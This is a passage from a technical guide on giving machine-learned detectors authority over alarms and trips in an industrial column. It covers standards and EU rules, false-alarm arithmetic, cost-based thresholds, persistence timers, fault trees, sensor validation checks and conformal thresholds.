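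CISA and its partners advise caution about active control by AI because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control when no human is involved. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person must step in.

The agencies also want companies to set thresholds for returning control to non-AI systems, for example when a model's performance falls too low. They give no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own. For the column, a workable rule might return the valves to the ordinary controller if the model misses two consecutive 30-second outputs, or if its predicted level differs from the measured one by more than 5 points for two minutes. However, the ordinary controller reads the same transmitters, so returning control to it won't correct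 a bad measurement.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves room for learned models to gain authority. The agencies write that a company's software safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection as its practices mature, but they do not define how much maturity is enough. A company that wants to make that move has to find its criteria elsewhere, most naturally in the standards for protective equipment.

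### Standards for AI in safety functions

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. The main international document on AI in this field is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469. It covers three ways of using AI:

- **AI inside a safety function.** The learned detector decides when the safety system closes the column's feed valve.
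- **Conventional protection around AI.** A learned controller moves the valves, and a fixed trip at 90 percent protects the column from its mistakes.
- **AI in design.** Engineers use a model to help choose the trip limit or write the trip's logic, and the finished trip contains no AI.

Engineers need different evidence for each use. If a detector is part of the safety function, they have to show that it recognises overfills. When conventional protection surrounds a learned controller, they have to show that the fixed trip works whatever the controller does, which is usually easier. AI used in design cannot misread a sensor during operation, but a mistake it introduces can remain in the finished trip for years, so engineers have to verify its work as they would a colleague's.

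ISO/IEC then rate an application on two scales. Its *technology class* is based on how far developers can show that the AI meets existing functional-safety standards, and its *usage level* on how much the AI can ultimately affect the system. Together, the scales give a rough, qualitative ranking of risk.

A model's class on the technology scale depends largely on whether anyone understands the relationship it represents. A model based on a known physical law, such as the link between pressure, density and level, can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to check against the standards, but an autoencoder with fifty inputs usually is not. The same autoencoder has a lower usage level when it writes to a log than when it trips the column, so it carries much less risk even though its technology class is the same.

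When developers cannot show compliance directly, the report offers a three-stage process in which they select the properties the system needs and derive criteria for accepting it. It also warns against models that keep learning in service, because their behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. A company that gives a detector authority over a trip should therefore freeze the model and test each retrained version as a new one.

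TR 5469 does not give a company permission to use AI in a trip. ISO/IEC acknowledge that when TR 5469 came out, the mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. An engineer has to check the standard that governs a safety system before considering a learned model for it.

A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says in its *New Work Item Proposal* that specialists in AI and functional safety are writing the series together, and that the proposed second part gives guidance on the same three uses. ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on the committee draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a supplier who promises conformity with one may have to revise the product later.

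### European rules and dates

EU law is starting to attach duties to some of these levels of authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It also changed how the Act treats machinery and redefined "safety component", a term that helps determine whether a system is high-risk.

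Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system meant solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate a task does not have a safety purpose. A detector that trips the column therefore qualifies, but an energy-saving adviser normally would not. A model that blocks false trips is less clear-cut, because its supplier could describe it as a way to improve production. It appears to qualify under the second criterion, however, because its failure could block the response to a real overfill.

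The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for uses that the Act lists itself, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment |
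| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The January date, which has no transition period, comes from Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a sourcing company's guide for importers. The AI Act's list of uses does not include running a chemical column, so the 2028 dates are more likely to matter for the example plant.

Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data and keep technical documentation. The system must record events, allow human oversight and be adequately accurate and robust. For components of regulated products, these duties apply only if the law covering the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that regularly retrains a detector should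 ask when retraining counts as such a change.

A pump or compressor is a machine, so a machine-learned safety component supplied with it comes under the EU Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. From January 2027, the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The European Commission has yet to add the detailed AI requirements.

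Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that moving machinery out of the AI Act leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The gap is real, but the move did not create all of it, because the Act's own rules for AI in regulated products will not apply until August 2028 either.

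A further delay is a reasonable worry. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards behind the high-risk rules and had so far published only one standard, on quality management. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards for machinery in the meantime, but most of them do not exist yet.

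### The cost of withholding authority

Caution also carries a risk, because a learned model may recognise a developing hazard before any reading crosses the limit for a fixed trip. Suppose the detector identifies an overfill from the flows and pressures when the column is at 60 percent, which at the fastest rate of filling is 15 minutes before the trip. The early warning adds little if the trip works, but the extra time could prevent damage if a wrong density setting is about to delay the trip.

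At Texas City, the flows had shown the problem for hours while the level reading fell. But a simple flow balance would have shown it too, so a fair test of a learned model compares it with the best simple rule engineers can write, not only with a single limit.

The case for giving a model authority to trip the plant depends heavily on how rarely it stops a healthy one. On the invented figures above, that authority would prevent one unanswered overfill in about 1,100 years. With one false shutdown a year, it is worthwhile only if an overfill costs more than about $228 million. With one false shutdown every 20 years, the threshold drops to about $11 million, which a serious accident could easily exceed.

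How much authority a model should have also depends on what an operator could do with the same information. The column's operator needs about two minutes to notice an alarm and close the feed, so a 15-minute warning gives most of the benefit without automatic action. If a compressor fails within seconds, an operator has no time to act on a warning. Operators also do not always act when they have time, as the spills at Marshall and Huntington Beach showed. Where staff have repeatedly explained away correct alarms, an automatic trip is easier to justify.

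### An agent that can reboot a running process

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested a learned model with authority to act on its own. The model defends a replica of a small industrial network against intruders. The network has three supervisory computers and two controllers that each run a simulated water tank.

Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets moving through the network. It can then wait, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its login details and network address, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt production.

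The agent learned by trying to keep a total cost low. A tampered process costs 10 points in every 30-second period, and an intruder's progress on a supervisory computer costs up to 3.5. Resetting a process costs 3 points, resetting a computer 2 and resetting everything 12. If tampering would last just one more period, resetting a process is worthwhile once the probability of tampering exceeds:

3 ÷ 10 = 30 percent

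At exactly that probability, seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process. Tampering that lasts longer justifies a reset at a lower probability. Resetting this readily may be sensible for a tank that restarts at once, but the example column takes 12 hours to restart, or 1,440 of the agent's periods. Anyone adapting the method to such a plant would have to penalize process resets far more heavily.

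Le and Stadler recorded 14 days of traffic on the replica and used it to build a faster simulation for training. The best version of the agent continually updates 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got. In the simulation, it outperformed a fixed-threshold rule against all three types of attacker. On the replica, it performed nearly as well as an ideal agent that could see the intruder's every step.

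These results support giving a model some authority, but they do not show that it detects hazards earlier than a fixed limit would. The threshold rule also used estimated probabilities of intrusion, so the learned agent's advantage came from choosing when and where to act. The published comparison uses total cost, which combines needless resets with successful attacks, and plant operators would need to know each separately. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best agent also relies on a model of how its attacker behaves. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other kinds of attack.

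They also leave operational safety for future work, and this gap is the main obstacle to using the agent in a plant. The six packet counts do not include the tank's level, so the agent reboots the controller without knowing whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. Unlike a trip, a reboot does not necessarily make the tank safe, because the plant's design determines where the valves go when a controller stops responding.

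A plant could still use the agent with less authority. Pogorelec suggests displaying the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer, which would not require reinforcement learning. If the controllers can run safely without the supervisory computers, the agent might also reset those computers one at a time. Before a process reset, an operator should check the tank's level and valve positions. The company should remove the option to reset everything, because it could leave the plant without operator screens and tank controllers at the same time.

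## Setting thresholds for alarms and shutdowns

Once a company decides to let the learned detector raise an alarm or close the feed valve, an engineer has to choose the score at which it does so. This *threshold* determines how often the detector makes each of its two errors.

### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose the column's detector produces scores that average 10 in normal operation and 15.4 when the column is overfilling. In both cases, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap slightly, so no threshold separates them completely. For simplicity, assume the detector produces only one score during each overfill.

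| Threshold | Normal scores above it | False alarms | Overfills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3% | 66 a day | 0.03% |
| 13.1 | 0.1% | 3 a day | 1% |
| 14 | 0.003% | 33 a year | 8% |
| 15.2 | 0.00001% | 1 in ten years | 42% |

Moving the threshold can reduce either false shutdowns or missed hazards, but only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the company needs a better detector, whose curves for normal and hazardous conditions lie further apart.

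Whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed hazards depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety monitors, contrasts collision avoidance in aircraft with lift doors. Designers tolerate very few false alarms in the aircraft because each one interrupts its mission. A lift door that stays open is a small nuisance because people can take the stairs. Designers therefore accept more false alarms there, but very few failures to detect someone in the doorway.

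*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured the tradeoff between false alarms and missed changes in simulations. With a threshold strict enough for a single test, the monitor raised a false alarm in 90 percent of healthy runs, because it checked 20 connections over 151 overlapping time windows in each run. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive high values before an alarm cut this to 10 percent. But the strictest setting missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

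### From percentages to alarms

The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal samples that a detector flags. A rate of 0.1 percent sounds low, but the column's detector makes 2,880 decisions a day:

2,880 × 0.001 = 2.88 false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses the same conversion to compare detectors, and notes that a rate of 1 percent would mean about 29 false alarms a day. Each site has to decide whether three a day is acceptable. The number a control room accepts is its *alarm budget*.

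At the same false-alarm percentage, a detector that produces scores more often creates more false alarms to check. The detector in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) works on readings taken every 10 seconds, and its threshold allows about one false alarm every three hours, or eight a day, which is also close to 0.1 percent. One of Blakely's neural detectors produces only one score for every 20 from the others, so at 0.1 percent it would raise about one false alarm a week.

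Operators also need to know what fraction of alarms are real. In ten years, the column's detector raises about 10,500 false alarms, while the column is at risk of overfilling once. If the detector catches 99 percent of overfills, roughly one alarm in 10,600 is real. Catching every overfill would hardly change that fraction.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in computer security. In his example, a network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion and falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, only 2 percent are real. A detector that catches only 70 percent of intrusions but falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless records does much better, with 58 percent of its alarms real.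 Axelsson judged from research on control rooms that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

For at least half of the column's alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in ten years. A company might set the same limit for false trips. The detector makes about 10.5 million decisions in ten years, so either limit allows only about one false detection per ten million decisions. An alarm without an overfill can still be useful if it reveals a failed transmitter, but a trip caused by a failed transmitter shuts down a healthy column.

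An error rate this low is very hard to demonstrate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a method that compares each new score with *n* scores from normal data kept out of training. If *k* of those are at least as high as the new one, the method assigns it the value:

p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Flagging only scores with a p of 0.001 or less keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.1 percent, under assumptions discussed below. But p cannot be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of normal scores. Limiting the false-positive rate to one in ten million therefore requires about ten million normal scores, which would take nine and a half years to collect from a column that did not change during that time.

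Engineers can fit a smooth curve to fewer scores and extend it, but this method doesn't provide the guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software offers it as an option. The last row of the table of thresholds has the same weakness, because it relies on the bell curve being accurate more than five standard deviations from the average.

### Why false alarms come in clusters

The average of 2.88 flagged scores a day holds as long as the false-positive rate stays at 0.1 percent. Counting each flagged score as a separate alarm also assumes that the errors are independent, meaning one false positive does not make the next more likely.

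Sensor data break this assumption because little changes in 30 seconds. A disturbance or faulty transmitter that raises one score will probably raise the next one too. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017) point out in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes* that feedback control adds to the effect, because it can link successive readings even when the uncontrolled process would not. The 1,050 flagged scores in a year might be 50 episodes of 21 scores each. This clustering means fewer interruptions for the operators, but it invalidates any calculation that multiplies the error rates of successive scores.

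Hennhöfer and colleagues' guarantee depends on the related assumption that the order of the samples carries no information. They acknowledge that time series violate this assumption and that newer versions of the method try to relax it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies the method to robot arms, adds that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the machine can shift the scores after engineers have set the threshold.

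In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) set thresholds that 0.5 percent of normal readings were expected to exceed. In later data from the test turbines, an average of 13.5 percent of readings in the normal cases exceeded them, 27 times the expected rate. The same increase would turn the column's three false alarms a day into 78. The engineer should therefore check the threshold on normal data from a later period and count episodes as well as individual scores.

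### What each error costs

Suppose the detector could report the probability *p* that a hazard is present. Tripping the column costs C_false if there is no hazard, so the expected cost of tripping is (1 − p) × C_false. Not tripping costs C_miss if there is one, so the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Tripping is cheaper when:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The earlier figure of $205,000 for a false trip covered only the column. If the trip also stops neighbouring units and costs $1 million, and an unanswered overfill costs $500 million, the limit is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2 percent. The column should then trip even if there is a 99.7 percent chance that it is healthy, because the remaining 0.3 percent is above the limit.

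Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule and warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A correct trip also stops production. If that costs the same $1 million as a false trip, failing to trip during an overfill costs $499 million more than tripping, and the limit becomes exactly 1 in 500. The correction is negligible here, but it matters when the two costs are close.

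Because one accident costs as much as 500 false trips, a trip is justified only if the alarm has at least a 0.2 percent chance of being real. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an average alarm has only a 1-in-10,600 chance of being real, which is about 20 times too low. Tripping on every alarm would cause about 10,500 false trips for each overfill.

With the two bell curves from the start of this section, an engineer can look for the cheapest threshold by adding up the average yearly costs:

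| Threshold | Cost of false trips | Cost of missed overfills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $33 million | $4 million | $37 million |
| 14.5 | $3.6 million | $9.2 million | $12.8 million |
| 15.2 | $0.1 million | $21 million | $21.1 million |

The lowest total is close to 14.5, although the detector then misses 18 percent of overfills. Without any protection, the average cost would be $50 million a year.

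These totals apply when the detector is the column's only protection. If an independent safety system stops 99 in 100 of the overfills that the detector misses, the average extra cost of a miss falls to about $5 million. The threshold for a trip then rises to 1 ÷ 6, or 17 percent, which reduces false shutdowns.

The cost of a false trip should also include the risk of restarting. In the earlier case without a safety system, suppose one restart in 1,000 leads to an accident as costly as the overfill. That adds $500,000 to the cost of each false trip and raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. If the chance is one in 100, it adds $5 million and raises the limit to 1.2 percent. A company that ignored this higher risk would set its limit six times too low, and some of its trips would create more danger than they removed.

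### When the model's probability is wrong

The cost rule works only if the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that when the model outputs 0.2 percent, a hazard is present in about 2 of every 1,000 such cases. An anomaly score is not a probability, and a model that outputs probabilities may be miscalibrated because it was trained on an unrealistic mixture of data.

Developers often give a model many more examples of hazards than the plant would ever produce. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that normal operation and hazards each look the same in service as they did in training. In terms of odds, the correction is:

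corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a hazard in service ÷ odds in the training data)

Suppose half of the training examples were overfills, and the model outputs a 99 percent chance of an overfill, or odds of 99 to 1. In service, only about one decision in 10.5 million coincides with an overfill, so the corrected probability is about 1 in 106,000. This is less than 1/200 of the 0.2 percent limit, but comparing the uncorrected 99 percent with that limit would trip the column. The model would have to output more than 99.995 percent before a trip was worthwhile.

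Elkan describes a simple type of model, the naive Bayes classifier, that often ranks cases in the right order but reports probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent. If such a model reports 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent, the rule fails to respond to a hazard. Overestimating the chance causes a false shutdown.

For such a model, Elkan suggests finding the right threshold by experiment. The column's normal records can show how many false trips a threshold would cause, but they contain too few overfills to show how many it would miss. To estimate missed overfills, the engineer has to rely on simulations or records from similar columns.

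### Reducing false trips by waiting or checking

A *persistence timer* lets the detector act only after several consecutive scores above the threshold. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated what this gains and costs for a reading that averages 0 in normal operation and 2 during a fault. They chose a threshold at which the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates were equal, and required the same number of consecutive low readings to clear the alarm:

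| Readings required | False-alarm and missed-alarm rates | Average delay in readings | Delay at one reading every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 14% | 1.3 | 38 seconds |
| 3 | 6% | 2.9 | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 3% | 5.0 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 1% | 7.7 | 3.8 minutes |

The column's level rises by at most one point between scores, so requiring five readings can use up almost 8 of the 10 points between the trip limit and the start of damage. In an example from Adnan and colleagues, false alarms must not exceed 4 percent, missed alarms 3 percent and the average delay six readings. Only the four-reading timer meets all three limits.

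These results assume independent readings, which overstates how well the timer prevents false trips. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, three independent false positives would occur in a row about once in 950 years. If each false positive instead has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the 2.88 flagged scores a day form 1.44 episodes. A quarter of those last for at least three scores, which gives about 130 false trips a year.

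The timer works even less well when conditions change. In Tulsyan and colleagues' simulation of a chemical reactor, a timer of 15 steps reduced both error rates to 5.7 percent on average, but they still reached 14 percent at the worst moment. A timer of 25 steps lowered that peak to 6.5 percent. With steps of 36 seconds, the two timers last 9 and 15 minutes. The example column can go from its high-level alarm to damage in 12.5 minutes, which is less than the longer delay. The industry guidelines that Tulsyan and colleagues cite recommend much shorter delays, of 60 seconds for level and temperature and 15 seconds for flow and pressure.

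Short delays can prevent many false alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second delay in an intensive care unit halved the number of false alarms, and a 19-second delay cut it by two thirds. Liu and colleagues used a much longer delay, counting a wind-turbine alert as an event only after it had built up for the equivalent of 12 hours. Their detector still produced 4 false events and caught only 5 of 18 real anomalies.

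Engineers can also use a *deadband*, in which the alarm starts at a higher limit and clears at a lower one, so a score that hovers around one limit doesn't repeatedly switch the alarm on and off. A deadband doesn't prevent a trip, because the valve closes the first time the score crosses the limit.

For trips, it is more useful to alert the operator at a score of 13.1 and close the valve at 15.2. On the bell curves above, the operator gets about three false alarms a day, but the column trips falsely only about once in ten years. The drawback is the delay while the score climbs from one threshold to the other. If the score rises by half a point a minute during an overfill, the trip comes about four minutes after the alarm.

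The system could instead trip only when a second signal, such as the flow balance, confirms the detector's alarm. If the flow balance is wrong 1 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the detector's, confirmed false alarms fall from 1,050 a year to about ten. The check adds no delay if both signals are ready at once, but noisy flow meters may need two minutes of averaging. A failure in either signal can also prevent a necessary trip.

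| Method | Time used in the example | Largest rise in level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three consecutive scores | 1 minute or more | 2 points or more | A lasting sensor fault outlasts the timer |
| Alarm at 13.1, trip at 15.2 | About 4 minutes | 8 points | A weak or slowly rising score may never reach the trip |
| Agreement with a flow balance | 0 to 2 minutes | 4 points | Either signal can block the trip |

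The flow balance is probably the best choice for the column because it adds new information and leaves most of the response time. Using all three methods in sequence would take at least seven minutes when the flow meters need averaging, which is longer than the five minutes between the trip limit and damage.

### From a tolerable accident rate to the model's error rates

Companies also set accident rates they will tolerate, especially where lives are at risk. Engineers use a *fault tree* to translate such a rate into requirements for each part of the protection, starting with the accident and working back through the failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them is enough, and multiply the probabilities of independent failures when all of them must happen together.

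Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the method to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The fault tree allows the model to miss signs on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 signs.

The time available to stop the aircraft allows the camera to supply 12 images of a sign. If the warning depended on a single image, the model could miss the sign in only 0.02 percent of images. Pai instead requires at least 6 detections in the 12 images, so the system misses a sign only if the model fails on 7 or more. If the model misses each image with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance of that is:

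P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within 2 in 10,000 if m is at most about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. He calculates that developers need 26,393 independent test samples to measure a rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a larger error.

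Successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges, but he argues that assuming they are is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. If glare hides one sign in ten throughout all 12 images, the model meets its requirement because it misses only 10 percent of images, but the system misses 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the tolerable rate. Developers therefore have to test whole sequences, as Pai also requires. He leaves false detections for future work, so his method does not yet limit false alarms.

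Suppose the company tolerates one unanswered overfill of the column in 10,000 years, or one in 1,000 demands, and one false trip from the detector in 20 years. As calculated earlier, a detector that misses one overfill in ten meets the overfill limit when paired with a safety system that fails on one demand in 100.

If the detector decides on a single score, it must miss no more than 10 percent of hazardous scores and wrongly flag no more than one normal score in 21 million. Requiring three high scores out of five takes up to two minutes but, if the errors are independent, relaxes those limits to about 24 percent and two in 1,000. The new limit on wrong flags is realistic enough to test, but the engineer still has to replay whole recordings to see whether the errors cluster.

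The fault tree also multiplies the failure rates of the safety system and the detector as if they failed independently, but they share three transmitters. If a wrong density setting disables both on one demand in 2,000, it accounts for half of the tolerable failures, and the detector can be allowed to miss at most one overfill in 20. If it disables both on one demand in 1,000, it accounts for all of the tolerable failures, even if the detector is otherwise perfect.

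## Checking sensor data before the model acts on it

Even a well-chosen threshold can't correct a score calculated from bad readings. Simple checks can catch many bad readings before they reach the model. But a real upset can look like a broken instrument, so a check can discard correct readings during an overfill and cause a missed hazard.

### Six checks in order

For the example column, the software could put every level reading through these checks, with invented limits:

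| Check | A reading fails if | Sensor fault it catches | Real upset it could reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Range | The signal is below 3.6 or above 21 milliamperes | Broken wire, failed electronics | An overfill, if someone sets the upper limit at the top of normal operation |
| 2. Rate of change | It moves more than 3 points in 30 seconds | Spike, sudden scaling error | Liquid draining fast through a broken pipe |
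| 3. Frozen value | It stays exactly the same for ten minutes | Stuck transmitter | Liquid above the top of the range, which can hold the reading at 100 percent |
| 4. Timestamp | It is over a minute old or out of order | Network delay, old data sent again | Any upset that also slows the network, such as a power dip |
| 5. Duplicates | It is more than 5 points from the middle of the three readings | Drift or offset in one transmitter | A real rise that only one transmitter shows because the other two are stuck |
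| 6. Physics | It disagrees with the flows in and out | A fault that affects all three transmitters | A leak, or liquid entering through a burst heating tube |

Checks on single transmitters come first because later checks combine readings. An old value from one transmitter would look like a disagreement with the other two, and one bad input can distort a model's estimates for healthy sensors.

Every instrument needs its own limit on how fast its readings can plausibly change. To keep his simulated attacks realistic, Blakely set the limit for each measurement in a simulated chemical plant at twice the fastest change in the data. The limits ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 units per second, so no single limit would have worked. A plant that set its limits this way using records from a month of steady operation might reject accurate readings during a fast upset.

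Many of Blakely's disturbances stayed inside each instrument's range, so a simple limit alarm couldn't detect them. One replaced live readings with an earlier recording. Replayed readings can pass the first three checks, and the timestamp check catches them only if the attacker hasn't also changed the timestamps.

False rejections also add up across checks. If each of the six wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of readings, one transmitter could produce about 17 false rejections a day. Tas and del Castillo (2025) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* that process-monitoring studies commonly run two tests side by side, and they found none that adjusted for the combined false-alarm rate.

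### A mass balance for the column

A *mass balance* compares the flows into and out of a vessel with the change in its contents. Suppose the bottom of the column has a cross-section of 5 square metres. One point of level is 3 centimetres of liquid, or 0.15 cubic metres, which weighs 105 kilograms. With flows in kilograms per minute, the expected change over *t* minutes is:

change in points = (feed − top product − bottom product) × t ÷ 105

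The normal feed is 210 kilograms a minute. If nothing leaves, the level rises by 2 points a minute, which is the column's maximum. Over ten minutes, the balance might give these results:

| Feed | Top product | Bottom product | Expected change | Change in reading | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Normal operation |
| 210 | 110 | 58 | +4 | +4 | A real rise in level |
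| 210 | 110 | 58 | +4 | 0 | Stuck transmitters, or a bottom flow meter that reads low |
| 210 | 110 | 100 | 0 | −4 | A leak, or drifting transmitters |

The last two rows show why the system shouldn't automatically discard the level reading when the balance check fails. The flow meter may be wrong, or the missing liquid may have leaked out.

The time window also matters because meter error accumulates. If each flow meter is accurate to 1 percent and their errors are independent, the combined error is about 2.6 kilograms a minute, which amounts to a quarter of a point over ten minutes but 35 points over a day. A limit of 2 points over ten minutes would expose stuck transmitters within about a minute during the fastest overfill, but would miss a drift of one point a day. The formula also leaves out liquid held higher up in the column, so the limit needs to be wider at start-up, when that part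 fills.

The mass balance can't detect a wrong density setting. The transmitters measure the liquid's pressure, which depends on its mass per square metre, and the balance is also based on mass. If hot liquid expands and its density falls from 700 to 620 kg/m³, its mass and the reading stay the same while the surface rises. A reading of 80 percent then means a true level of about 90 percent. To find this error, the plant needs a temperature correction or an instrument that locates the surface directly, such as a radar gauge.

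In a larger plant, engineers can search the equations systematically for possible checks. For example, Mohammadi and colleagues describe three connected tanks with 12 equations and 10 unknown quantities. Because there are more equations than unknowns, engineers can calculate some quantities in two ways and compare the results. The researchers' software found three such checks, each covering a different part of the system.

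### Residual tests and slow drift

A residual test flags a reading when it differs too much from a model's prediction. If the residuals normally follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, Mohammadi and colleagues set the limit at:

J = σ × z

The value of z depends on the tolerated false-alarm rate and is 2.58 for 1 percent. At that rate, the limit for a soft sensor with a typical error of 2 points is 5.2 points. In the system, σ changes with operating conditions, so the limit widens when the process is noisy. This prevents false alarms but also lets larger errors through during a rough start-up.

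A small, lasting error may never reach such a limit. The *cumulative-sum test* adds up the residuals so that small errors in the same direction accumulate. For a residual r, it keeps two running totals:

high total = max(0, previous high total + r − k)

low total = max(0, previous low total − r − k)

The allowance k removes ordinary noise, and the test raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit h. Suppose the column's daily average residual has a standard deviation of 1 point, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. If a transmitter starts to drift upwards by 0.2 points a day, the high total grows like this, leaving out the noise:

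| Day | Residual | High total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.4, alarm |

The test takes about 10 days on average to detect a constant offset of 1 point, compared with about 52 days for a limit on single-day values with the same false-alarm rate.

These settings give a false alarm about once in 465 days, provided the daily residuals are independent. But a week of unusual feed could keep the residuals high for days. Tas and del Castillo note that data from the Tennessee Eastman process are strongly correlated over time, and that ignoring this makes false-alarm rates look lower than they are.

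A slow process change, such as fouling that distorts the soft sensor's inputs, can set off the same alarm as a drifting transmitter, so the technician should check the transmitter against an independent measurement before adjusting it. Engineers also have to keep the soft sensor from retraining on the transmitter's readings, because it would learn to reproduce the drift.

### Recognising unfamiliar data

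Readings can pass all these tests and still be unlike any data the model was trained on, for example when the plant starts making a new product. Researchers call such readings *out-of-distribution*.

One way to recognise it is to draw a boundary around the training data and flag everything outside. Another is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how far their predictions spread:

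disagreement = average of (each prediction − average prediction)²

If three networks predict levels of 49, 50 and 51, the disagreement is 0.7. If they predict 40, 50 and 66, it is 115, and none of the predictions is very trustworthy. Mohammadi and colleagues demonstrate this with ten networks trained on noisy examples of the curve y = x³, with x between −2 and 2. The networks' uncertainty grew when x was outside that range.

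The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. If cooling-water temperature hardly mattered during training, they may all give it almost no weight, and their predictions then won't diverge when it becomes abnormal. A boundary around the training data covers every variable, but it becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, neither method was consistently better.

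### Conformal thresholds

Both methods produce a score, and the engineer still needs a limit for it. The comparison with n normal scores kept out of training, introduced earlier for p-values, can also supply a fixed limit, called a *conformal threshold*. The engineer sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position:

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and a is the tolerated false-positive rate. With 999 scores and a rate of 0.1 percent, the position is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the threshold is the highest score. With 998 scores, the formula still gives position 999, but there is no 999th score. A rate of 0.1 percent therefore requires at least 999 normal samples.

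If a new normal score comes from the same conditions as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the highest. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this holds largely regardless of which model produced the scores. In *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, Burger (2025) suggests turning the rankings into a chart that operators can follow instead of the raw score.

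The minimum of 999 scores is a poor target, however, because the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets an engineer might have collected. A particular set has a 14 percent chance of producing a rate above 0.2 percent. With 9,999 scores, the threshold is the tenth highest and that chance falls to about half a percent. More data also gives some protection against mislabeled samples. With 999 scores, a single unnoticed upset could set the threshold and hide every later upset that scores lower, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many hazards are missed.

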